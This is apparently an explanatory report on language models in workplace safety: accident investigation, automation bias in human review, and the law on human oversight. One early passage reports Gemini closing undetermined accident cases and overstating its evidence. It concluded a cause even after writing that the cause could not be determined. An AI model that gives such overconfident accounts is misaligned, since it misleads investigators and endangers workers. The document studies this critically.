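| Model | Closed, when the cause was known | Left open, when it was undetermined | Closed after losing other evidence | Closed after losing the key evidence |
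|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 58.5% | 100% | 92.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 78.3% | 85.4% | 82.6% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81.2% | 18.7% | 92.8% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training on investigations | 44.9% | 93.5% | 52.2% | 26.1% |

Gemini named the right cause in 84% of the cases, but it also closed 17 of the 41 cases (41%) that officials had left undetermined. The small sample gives that share a margin of error of about ±15 points, but the results after the key evidence was gone are hard to dismiss. In one case, a small aircraft failed to climb and hit trees. A later test found low compression in one cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test and the maintenance records were missing. Gemini closed the case even after writing that the precise mechanical reason could not be determined.

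GPT-6 Sol did much better, so not all current models have this problem. But it had an advantage, because Bi and colleagues defined the key evidence as the items that GPT-6 Sol itself had cited. The trained Qwen model became cautious, but it also left open more than half the cases that it should have closed. When it left a case open, it named the specific missing evidence only 32% of the time.

How often the models overstated their evidence is less certain. As judges, GPT-6 Sol found overstatement in 91% of Gemini's answers and Claude Sonnet 5 found it in 55% of the same answers, though both ranked Gemini below the trained model. The cases also come from specialist investigators with large files, whereas a contractor's file on the trench might hold six photographs and two statements. It would be easy to stop at "the rain caused it" before asking why the crew was working under walls cut for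 drier soil.

Past cases can help a model reach a better explanation. In *Multi-Field Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Maritime Accident Root Cause Analysis* (2026), a model without access to similar cases blamed an explosion on alcohol vapours because the crew had been drinking. Given records of similar accidents, it correctly identified propane. This is one of two cases the paper uses to show the method working, so it doesn't measure how common such errors are. Past cases could also mislead a model. If a contractor's old reports usually blame careless workers, the model may do the same.

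Most research on accident reports addresses an easier task. It mainly extracts predefined facts or assigns codes to finished reports, according to *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis* (2026). *Automated Hazard Detection in Construction Sites Using Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2025) had a model sort OSHA reports into 43 accident types, and the model's labels matched the author's 89% of the time on a sample. One output gives the accident cause as a motor pack falling and crushing the employee. An investigator would still need to ask why it fell.

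Smetana, Neece and Khazanovich (2026), in *AISA*, trained small classifiers on more than 100,000 severe-injury reports that employers had made to OSHA. The classifiers assigned standard codes for the event and for the injury's source, nature and body part, with 75% accuracy on a separate set of reports. The researchers describe two further labels, for hospitalisation and amputation, as "degenerate", which usually means that a classifier gives nearly the same answer every time. Hospitalisation and amputation are the facts that most often decide whether the 24-hour deadline applies. Such coding helps a company count its accidents, but good coding scores are not evidence that a model can find out why the accidents happened.

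### Corrective action and restart

Once the investigator has an explanation, the company has to choose what to change. For the trench, it could retrain the foreman, require a trench box after heavy rain, or fit an alarm to the pump. The choice depends on cost, on the other sites with the same problem, and on whether crews will follow the new arrangement. A rule question can check whether an option is lawful, but all three are, so it can't test the choice between them. Lee and colleagues found that the models' HAZOP worksheets favored procedures, which is a reason for caution here.

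Models may be more useful for connecting an accident to later plans. Smetana and colleagues also tested a search system that finds past accidents relevant to a planned highway job, and it performed far better than chance. The aim is for each new accident to appear in the next job safety analysis for similar work. Showing whether that leads planners to choose stronger controls would require comparing the plans themselves.

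Deciding whether to restart work can take hours or weeks, often with a client waiting. After a collapse, a trench with new shoring and a fresh inspection may comply with every rule again by the next morning. But if the investigator still doesn't know why the wall failed, the same cause may be present in the trench next door. A sound decision has to address every explanation that is still plausible. Neither the chemical emergency test nor the investigation test includes a decision about restarting work, so good scores on them would not support letting a model authorise a restart.

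### Checking a plan before anyone follows it

Workplace safety could copy a method from cybersecurity. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) gave two models 200 real incidents from a financial organisation and asked them to propose response plans from a fixed list of actions. Software that used no language model then checked each plan against three kinds of rule.

| Kind of rule | In the cybersecurity test | A possible version for the trench |
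|---|---|---|
| Required step | Isolate a computer that shows signs of a particular attack | Call the emergency services if anyone is buried |
| Order | Collect evidence before restoring a computer | Support the walls before rescuers enter |
| Approval | Get approval before isolating or restoring a computer | Get the competent person's approval before work restarts |

The software adds required steps that a plan omits, adds missing steps that must come before others, and removes actions that lack required approval. Across 800 plans, it removed 466 actions, most of them proposals to restore a computer. Every violation concerned approval, so the main test shows little about how well the rules for required steps and their order work on real incidents.

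Simply putting the rules in the prompt did not reliably reduce violations. The share of plans containing a violation fell from 54% to 47% for GPT-5.2 but rose from 36% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The human plans had no violations, but this comparison is weak because Barbieri and colleagues had no approval logs and inferred people's approvals from the type of task.

A workplace version would need its own list of actions, written by people who know the site, and a reliable way to turn a model's free text into items on that list. It would also need facts about the incident to trigger the rules. For example, software can insert "call the emergency services" only if it has received information that a person is buried.

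Approval rules need the most care. Deleting an unapproved action is fairly safe when the action is restoring a computer, but deleting "evacuate the trench" because nobody approved it could kill someone. The rules would have to require approval for entering and restarting, but never for leaving. They would also need an order of priority, so that the duty to preserve the scene can't delay a rescue.

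The developers would then have to test it on past accidents and drills that trigger every rule, sometimes several at once, using real records of who approved what and when. A plan can pass every check even if someone approved it for bad reasons. For example, if the competent person agreed to the restart after reading yesterday's notes, the software would find her name and the time in the right place and let the crew back in.

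## Does human review catch the model's mistakes?

In the Evotix survey, nearly every organisation that used AI outputs for safety decisions reported that a person reviewed them before anyone acted. The case for using an imperfect model depends heavily on this review. For example, a model that lists two thirds of the hazards could still be useful if the reviewer reliably adds the rest.

### Checking a list and making one

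Suppose the model drafts a twelve-line checklist for a trench. One line wrongly allows the soil pile to be 1 foot from the edge, when the rule requires at least 2. The checklist also omits cracks in the ground behind the edge. The competent person can catch the wrong distance by comparing each line with the rule, but nothing on the page prompts her to think of cracks. To notice that omission, she has to make her own list and compare the two, which is most of the work the model was meant to save.

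A reviewer can therefore check every line carefully and still approve an incomplete list. GPT-4o's list of the risks of heating solvents, for example, would probably have passed a line-by-line check, although it left out burns and the effects of breathing the vapour. Training slides from Michigan Tech warn that understaffed teams "edit for style" when they review safety procedures written by AI, and overlook missing controls. This warning is an opinion rather than a finding, but it fits research on automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine reports, or fails to report, without enough independent checking.

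*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that check software, distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as the 1-foot distance. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag, such as the cracks. The trials below mostly measure commission, because researchers can easily plant a wrong answer and see who accepts it. Omission is probably the bigger worry for hazard lists.

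### When professionals receive faulty advice

The best recent experiments come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial, run from June to August 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

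Physicians who received sound advice from the model on all six cases averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received faulty advice on three of the six averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. The physicians had training and were free to ignore the model, but its faulty advice still lowered their scores.

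The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice was worse than no advice. A simulated study of 223 health professionals suggests that it can be. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reviews the study and reports that incorrect recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below the baseline.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting a model's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,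 the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A real product's error rate may be very different from 12 in 40, so these results don't predict how often radiologists make mistakes at work. They do show that a run of correct suggestions and a senior reviewer don't ensure that later mistakes are caught.

In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judge how likely each of 10 patients was to need urgent care. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that accurate AI predictions improved participants' performance by 50 to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%. Some participants also saw notes on the relevant data, but the notes had little influence even when they contradicted the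 prediction. A safety department can't assume that an explanation beside the model's answer will help a reviewer spot a mistake.

Some evidence suggests that experts are less prone to automation bias on tasks that fit their work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three of the nine also tested experts on such tasks, and they found a much weaker bias. Several of the others paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake. This is a good reason to distrust older results from such workers, since a foreman whose crew is about to enter a trench has a stronger reason to check the model's answer. But the effects were large among the physicians and radiologists, who were also experts doing familiar tasks.

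### Are people and models better together?

Trials with planted errors show what happens when the advice is wrong, but most advice may be right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) estimates the overall effect by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

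People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is how most review works.

When people were better than the AI at the task, people and the AI together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One of the experiments shows both patterns.

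| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. This is encouraging for hazard identification, because people still did far better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on LABSHIELD's laboratory tasks. Reviewers may be less reliable on questions about exact rules, which the model may know better than they do.

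Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so individual figures may contain errors. But the two analyses share almost no studies, so errors are unlikely to have produced the same pattern in both.

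The contractor can't tell from either average how often a reviewer catches an error. Suppose sound advice raises a reviewer's score by 10 points in nine cases out of ten, and faulty advice lowers it by 20 points in the tenth. The average still rises by 7 points, even though the reviewer does worse in the cases that review is meant to catch.

### Evidence from safety work

Studies of safety tasks are fewer and less direct. In *Harnessing the power of ChatGPT to promote Construction Hazard Prevention through Design*, Uddin, Albert and Tamanna (2024) randomly assigned 162 engineering students to look for hazards in building designs with or without ChatGPT. Those who used it found about 40% more hazards. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can help beginners, but a student who has rarely seen a building site has more to gain from a list of possible hazards than a competent person does.

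Iyenghar (2025), in *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, examined expert review of ChatGPT's risk analyses for motorised gates, autonomous transport vehicles, weaving machines and printing presses. An expert corrected the analyses over several rounds. The final versions fully matched the established answers in all four cases, and ChatGPT also suggested additional scenarios. This shows that a model can follow good corrections, but it is weaker evidence that a reviewer will think of the right corrections for a new machine, which has no established answer.

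Neither study tested whether safety professionals would catch faulty advice, so the strongest evidence comes from studies of doctors and nurses. Their tasks differ from reviewing hazard lists in ways that could make mistakes easier or harder to catch. A physician judging a diagnosis has only one answer to accept or reject, which may make review easier, but a competent person can check a hazard list by inspecting the trench.

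### The competence shadow

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, offers a mathematical account of how reviewing a model's list could make a safety analysis worse. He begins with why safety competence resists benchmarking. Software developers can run a program and see whether it passes its tests, but he sees three obstacles to a similar test for safety work:

- The right answer depends on the setting. An unexpected movement of a robot's arm is a minor hazard in a supervised factory cell and a critical one in the home of someone with dementia.
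- Nobody can verify before a system is in use that a list of its hazards is complete.
- Experts legitimately disagree. Five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures combine to cause an accident.

He also divides competence into knowledge of the technology, knowledge of standards, operational experience, understanding of context, and judgement. He expects models to help mainly with standards and to lack much of the last three, which people acquire by seeing how their predictions turn out.

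These are good reasons to distrust a single score, but testing is still possible. A test can specify the setting, and experts who disagree about borderline hazards may still agree on the obvious ones.

The "shadow" is what a reviewer fails to consider because the model's list came first. Siddique describes four mechanisms and gives each an illustrative value:

1. Framing: the list sets the categories in which the reviewer thinks, so she can reach only 80% of the possible hazards.
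2. Attention: she spends 70% of her effort checking what is there, which leaves 30% for finding what isn't.
3. Confidence: she doubts herself when she thinks of something the model left out, and keeps only 70% of these findings.
4. Time: managers see a draft appear in minutes and cut the hours for the analysis from 40 to 24, or 60%.

He multiplies the four values:

r = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10

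A reviewer who would normally find 85% of the hazards that the model missed now finds about a tenth of that, or 8.6%.

### Four ways to divide the work

Siddique then compares four ways of working. Let h be the share of hazards that one person finds alone and m the share that the model finds alone. His example sets h at 0.85 and m at 0.65.

| Way of working | Share of hazards found | Result |
|---|---|---|
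| The model writes the list and one person reviews it | m + (1 − m) × r × h | 0.68 |
| Several people (k) and the model work separately, then someone merges their lists | 1 − ρb − (1 − ρ) × (1 − h)ᵏ × (1 − m) | 0.88, with three people |
| People do the safety reasoning and the model does the paperwork | h × (1 − εδ) | 0.84 |
| One person works first and the model then looks for gaps | h + (1 − h) × a × (1 − v) × m | 0.90 |

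When the person reviews the model's list, the model supplies 65% of the hazards and the reviewer adds a little from the remaining 35%:

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

That is well below the 85% she would have found with no model at all.

When she works first, she keeps her 85%. The model could find 65% of the other 15%, but her list narrows its search by 30% (v = 0.3), and she accepts only 70% of its suggestions (a = 0.7):

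0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 ≈ 0.90

In the second row, ρ (0.3) is how strongly the people's errors are linked to the model's, and b (0.4) is the chance of a shared blind spot. Multiplied together, they give the 12% of hazards that neither the people nor the model can catch. In the third row, ε (0.03) is the chance that real safety reasoning ends up in the paperwork, and δ (0.5) is the share of hazards this would affect.

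### Testing the formulas

Siddique acknowledges that nobody has measured these values in safety work, so 0.68 and 0.90 are only illustrations. The first formula is most useful for showing which measurement would matter, namely how much of their normal ability reviewers keep when looking for what the model missed. With h at 0.85 and m at 0.65, reviewing matches working alone if they keep about 67%. Siddique assumes they keep 10%. His warning would still hold if they kept considerably more than that, but not if they kept 80%.

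He also misstates the share of hazards the model must find for review to do no harm. He published 0.74, but his formula gives 0.84. The correction strengthens his case because it means the model must find more of the hazards.

The 0.88 for separate work is the score for three people and a model, while the baseline of 0.85 is for one person alone. With one person instead of three, the formula gives 0.84, slightly below the baseline. Three people without a model already reach 0.88, so the model adds less than a fifth of a percentage point. Siddique also subtracts the shared blind spot from the teams' score but not from the single person's, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to teams. It is more useful to compare separate work with three people who all review the model's list, and who would find 73% by his formula. This difference is a good reason to have people work separately, but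 it gives little reason to add a model to three people who already do.

The 90% score for working first assumes that the person has the full hours. Siddique writes that time pressure also affects a person who works first, but his formula leaves this out. If she has only 60% of the hours, as he assumes for the reviewer, she finds 51% of the hazards and the total is 67%, slightly worse than reviewing. If both ways of working get the full hours, working first scores 90% and reviewing scores 70%. A manager who has people work first but still cuts their hours could lose the whole benefit.

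The formulas also require a complete list of safety-critical issues, because they measure quality as the share of those issues that the team finds. Siddique argues that nobody can know all of them before use. Researchers could have a panel list the issues for a familiar job, but the list would again miss whatever the panel overlooked. Like the scoring in LabSafety Bench, the formulas don't penalize false alarms.

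His results also depend on how skilled the reviewer and the model are. A beginner who finds half of the hazards alone would find about 67% by reviewing the model's list, a gain of a third, so the 40% improvement among engineering students is compatible with his theory. An expert who finds 85% alone would do better by reviewing the list than by working first only if the model found more than about 91% of the hazards.

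In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) uses similar arithmetic to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. He criticises LabSafety Bench for judging models alone, when in practice a model would be an extra layer of protection for people who get tired or stop noticing familiar dangers. If a person finds 80% of hazards and a model finds 70%, both miss only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, so together they find 94%. If the person is tired on a night shift and finds only 50%, the two together find 85%.

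This calculation assumes that the person and the model make independent errors and that the person acts on every useful suggestion. In Siddique's terms, it assumes that the reviewer keeps 100% of her ability. If she kept 10%, she and the model would together find about 72%, less than the 80% she finds alone. Radpour recognises that uncritical deference is the most dangerous case, but he expects a model's errors to stay largely independent of the person's when it only advises. The medical trials give reason to doubt this independence when people see the advice first. His argument is much more convincing if the person finishes her own list before seeing the model's.

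### How many cases can one person review?

The contractor that runs 10,000 assessments a year has about 40 to review each day, over 250 working days. If the competent person has an hour a day for this, she can spend 90 seconds on each. Spending ten minutes on each would take 6 hours and 40 minutes a day and leave her little time to visit trenches.

She could review only the cases where the model raises an alarm. In the earlier example, that would be 1,160 cases a year, or about 46 minutes of review a day at ten minutes per case. But the 20 violations the model missed are all among the 8,840 cases she would no longer see. If she also read 500 of these at random, she could expect to see about one of the 20, and she would still have to recognise it as a violation.

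Using the model saves time only if checking its work is faster than doing the work. Suppose a reviewer needs 15 minutes to write a checklist herself and 5 to check the model's. Forty checklists would take her 10 hours to write and 3 hours 20 minutes to check, but she probably wouldn't be writing her own list as part of each check. If she did, most of the saving would disappear. A company that promises both a large saving and a full independent review should explain how its reviewers will have enough time.

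### Which changes to review help?

Some experiments support having reviewers make their own decision before they see the machine's advice. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance, and Siddique's formula shows why it could help reviewers catch hazards the model has left out. The best direct comparison again comes from medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which some clinicians saw the AI's opinion first and others saw it second. Both groups made better diagnoses than clinicians with conventional resources, but neither was shown to beat the AI alone. The AI-first group's result counts against the claim that seeing the model's answer first always does harm, though it may only reflect how strong the model was at diagnosis.

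For the trench, having the competent person work first could take fairly little extra effort. She would walk the site, write down what she found and only then open the model's list. She would save no time on the inspection, but the list might include something she had forgotten.

Planted errors are mainly useful for measuring how well reviewers catch mistakes. The contractor could remove known hazards from some of the model's drafts and count how many the reviewers restore. It should mostly plant omissions, since wrong entries are easier to spot, and it must correct every altered draft before a crew can use it. If reviewers restored 12 of 30 missing hazards, their catch rate would be 40%, plus or minus about 18 percentage points. Having similar people prepare the same lists from a blank page would show how much of their normal ability the reviewers kept, which Siddique had to assume. Reviewers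 who know that some drafts contain planted gaps may also read more carefully, though the medical trials did not test that.

The evidence for warnings is better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested them with 72 AI-trained physicians, who assessed six cases with advice from GPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw GPT-5.1's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one helped. A traffic light could also show green for an incomplete hazard list if all the models overlooked the same hazard.

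The case for requiring written reasons is less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. If a form requires a reason only when the reviewer disagrees, agreeing is easier. The contractor could instead ask for a short reason either way, such as what the reviewer saw at the trench that supports the answer. That takes longer, and people can write the same sentence every day.

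Reviewers need enough time, but the research does not show that adding a fixed number of minutes is enough for them to catch the model's mistakes. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed and suggests that the effect depends on the task. A reviewer who doesn't know what is missing could spend the extra time rereading the same text and still not notice the omission.

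Reviewers also need the authority to act on the errors they catch. If a reviewer notices cracks in a trench but can't keep workers out, catching the error won't prevent the harm. The argument for giving reviewers this authority rests more on how the work is done than on any experiment.

Companies could also have the model do a separate part of the work instead of writing a complete draft. *AutoAnalysis* found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the two. The researchers warn that this is a correlation, since studies that divided the work may differ in other ways. For the trench, the model could look up the limits for each soil type while the competent person decides which type the trench is in. She would still need to check the model's figures, but could do so against the text of the rule.

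### When review shifts the blame

Human review can be a safeguard even when it catches only some errors. If a model approves 20 unsafe trenches a year and the competent person stops 8 of them, those 8 crews are better off. Radpour argues that the model can also help the reviewer, because it may remind a tired inspector of something she missed.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that relying on human review can itself do harm. He finds that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably oversee algorithms. Policies that nevertheless require oversight create a false sense of security, which encourages organisations to adopt systems they might otherwise have rejected. They also make vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm these systems cause, since the reviewer can be blamed for missing the mistake.

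Suppose the trench wall fails along a crack that the model's checklist omitted. The vendor can say that its instructions required human review, and the contractor can produce a form signed by the competent person, who had 90 seconds for each of that day's 40 checklists. She made a mistake, but the contractor set her workload and the vendor sold a product that relied on her to find its omissions. If the investigation blames only her, both of those causes will remain in place for the next crew.

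Green writes about government officials who use algorithms to make decisions about the public. Human review may work better on a building site, where a competent person can check many of the facts by looking and the crew may notice if the checklist is wrong. His objection is strongest when the reviewer works in an office from the same notes the model received and has not seen the site.

Whatever the law requires of the reviewer, the contractor can test how well she catches omissions by removing hazards from some drafts and giving her those drafts at her normal workload. If she restores most of the hazards, the contractor has some reason to count her review as a safeguard. Until it has run such a test, it should assume that she will usually miss hazards the model left out.

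## Which decisions must or should stay with a person?

The law reserves some decisions for the contractor's reviewer, even if she catches little. In the United States, the rules that do this are much older than language models.

### What American law requires

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (OSH Act) makes employers responsible for protecting workers from recognised hazards, and they can't pass that duty to a software vendor. As of October 2026, OSHA appeared to have no regulation specific to AI in safety programmes, which matches the National Law Review article.

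Several OSHA standards specify who must carry out a task. A competent person must inspect trenches. A qualified person, someone whose credentials or experience have shown that they can solve problems of that kind, must design scaffolds. Before anyone enters a tank or another confined space that needs a permit, the entry supervisor must sign the permit. A model can help these people but can't take their place. Software that opened the tank unless the supervisor objected would break the rule, because the supervisor must sign first.

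Many other documents have no such rule. An employer could probably let a model write toolbox talks without anyone checking them, but would still be responsible for the result. The law firm Morgan Lewis argues in *Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026) that an employer can't credibly defend itself by saying the software raised no alert. Its example is an unusual site condition, such as a crane working at a warehouse.

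Ignoring alerts also creates a legal risk. If software keeps flagging the same area for falls and the company changes nothing, an injured worker's lawyers can use the logs to argue that the company knew about the hazard. If the company made the software less sensitive, they may call that wilful blindness. These predictions come from a firm that sells advice on the subject, but they are a good reason to decide, before switching the system on, who will respond to alerts.

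Morgan Lewis recommends that companies document safety decisions as human decisions. That is sensible only if a person really made them, since a rushed signature is weak evidence of who decided.

### The Purolea letter

A case from drug manufacturing shows how a regulator can act without a law on AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan in October 2025 and followed up with a warning letter dated 2 April 2026 (*Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026). The owner had told investigators that she used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records that would comply with FDA rules.

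The company hadn't checked that these documents were accurate and compliant. The FDA treated this as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), an existing rule that makes a manufacturer's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications. The company had also sold its products without first validating the manufacturing process. When investigators pointed this out, the owner said she hadn't known about the requirement because the AI agent never told her.

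The company had stopped production by the time of the letter. If it resumes and uses AI for this work, the FDA wants every output "reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of the quality unit.

The letter is not evidence that AI caused the conditions at the factory. Investigators also found insects and filth, and the company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) describes it as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI.

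The missing validation is an error of omission, like the cracks the model left off the trench checklist. The owner was unlikely to catch it by reading the documents because she didn't know the rule. OSHA has no general equivalent of the drug rule that would require a quality unit to approve every safety procedure, so the FDA's requirement doesn't carry over directly to a building site.

### When is a system high-risk in the EU?

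The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 6*, a system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that comes under certain EU product laws and needs an independent assessment before sale. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes safety components in utilities and road traffic, the monitoring of workers, and emergency dispatch.

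The Commission has published examples in *Critical Infrastructure* and in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are neither final nor binding. The last row of this table applies the same rules to the trench.

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes | It has a direct safety function |
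| A robot that patrols a heating plant and only detects problems | No | It can't intervene |
| Software that sets priorities for dispatching ambulances | Yes | Annex III lists this purpose |
| A camera that checks for hard hats purely for safety | Not as worker monitoring | The draft guidelines exclude systems used only for safety |
| The same camera, if managers also use it to appraise workers | Yes | It monitors and evaluates behaviour |
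| A model that advises on trench walls | Probably not | It judges soil rather than people, and no other entry clearly fits |

Some of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. It classes the patrol robot as not high-risk because the robot can only detect problems, but it classes a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges as high-risk because people could be hurt if the system missed one. If staff at the heating plant come to rely on the robot and stop doing their own rounds, a leak that it misses could also hurt someone.

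A vendor can't avoid the high-risk class simply by requiring a person to review the output. Article 6 exempts some systems on the Annex III list, such as those that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but never systems that profile people.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A system now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant only for user assistance or convenience fall outside that definition. This could encourage vendors to describe a safety chatbot as an assistant, but according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health and safety. The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of the Act with fewer obligations.

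The high-risk rules will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems covered by the product laws from 2 August 2028. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. Most Annex III systems already on the market by 2 December 2027 will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later.

### What Article 14 requires of oversight

Once the rules apply, the European Commission's text of *Article 14* will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system in a safe state. The oversight measures must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

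A high-risk system could make some decisions autonomously and still comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, provided that someone could monitor it properly and intervene. The article doesn't require a person to examine every output before it takes effect. It requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, with some exceptions.

The provider must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Faulty advice misled even the physicians in Pakistan who had AI training, so awareness may not help much. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unevenly the Act makes providers and the organisations that use their systems responsible for reducing this bias.

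It is also unclear how authorities will check whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. An authority could use a checklist to confirm that the contractor trained its reviewer and gave her a stop button, but it would need something closer to the test with planted omissions to find out whether she notices missing hazards.

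If the trench model isn't high-risk, Article 14 doesn't apply to it. A European contractor would still have the general duty to protect workers that a 1989 EU directive places on employers.

### Britain and Australia

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, applies the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which sets goals and largely leaves employers to choose how to meet them. The regulator expects employers to assess any use of AI that affects health and safety, and to reduce the risks so far as is reasonably practicable. Human review is one way to reduce them, and a British contractor that drops it should be able to explain what controls the risk instead.

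In New South Wales, Australia, the Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025 requires businesses to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the allocation of work by software doesn't put workers' health and safety at risk, for example through excessive workloads. This would matter if the contractor's software assigned one crew too many trenches in a day, but it has less bearing on whether a model's hazard list is complete.

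### When does review pay for itself?

Where the law leaves the choice open, a company can compare the cost of review with the losses it prevents. Review pays when

error rate × share caught × cost of an error > cost of a review

Suppose that 0.2% of the model's assessments are serious misses, which is the rate in the earlier example of 20 missed violations in 10,000 assessments. If reviewers catch half of them and each review costs $50, the break-even cost of an error is

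$50 / (0.002 × 0.5) = $50,000

In other words, the company pays for 1,000 reviews to catch one serious miss. Reviewing all 10,000 assessments costs $500,000 and catches 10.

The cost of an error is an average over all missed violations, most of which hurt nobody. If the company counts a death as a loss of $10 million and ignores lesser injuries, the average reaches $50,000, where review breaks even, when one miss in 200 leads to a death. Review prevents losses worth twice its cost if the rate is one in 100, but only a fifth of its cost if the rate is one in 1,000. Few contractors could say which of these rates is closest to their own.

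The result also depends on how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch only 10%, the break-even cost rises to $250,000. The contractor could make review cheaper by rushing it, but could lose more than it saves. Suppose each serious miss costs $100,000 on average, and a quick glance costs $2.50 and catches 5% of them. The glance prevents $10 of loss per case, while the full review prevents $100 for $50. Both prevent more loss than they cost, but the full review saves the company a net $50 per case and the glance only $7.50.

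### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats many small losses and one large loss as equal if they add up to the same amount. A company can compensate workers for a hundred sprained wrists and change how it works, but it can't reverse a death. This is a reason to have a person review some decisions that could lead to a death, even when the calculation comes out slightly against review.

It also leaves out who bears the risk. If the contractor skips the review, it saves $50, and the pipelayer takes the extra risk without necessarily knowing that software cleared his trench. According to a Mondaq recap of a February 2026 American Bar Association meeting, employees increasingly worry about whether AI rather than a person is making decisions that affect safety compliance and discipline. The contractor should at least tell the crew who or what approved the trench and let anyone refuse to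 enter without punishment, though a worker who needs the wages may still not feel free to refuse.

A model can repeat the same error at every site. The first reviewer to catch it can prevent the repeats if she reports it and someone fixes the system. If she only corrects the form in front of her, the next site gets the same bad advice.

Delay can cost more than the review. If five workers at $60 an hour wait half an hour for a reviewer, that adds $150, and the break-even cost of an error rises from $50,000 to $200,000. In a gas leak, people could die while waiting for someone to approve the evacuation.

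### Five criteria

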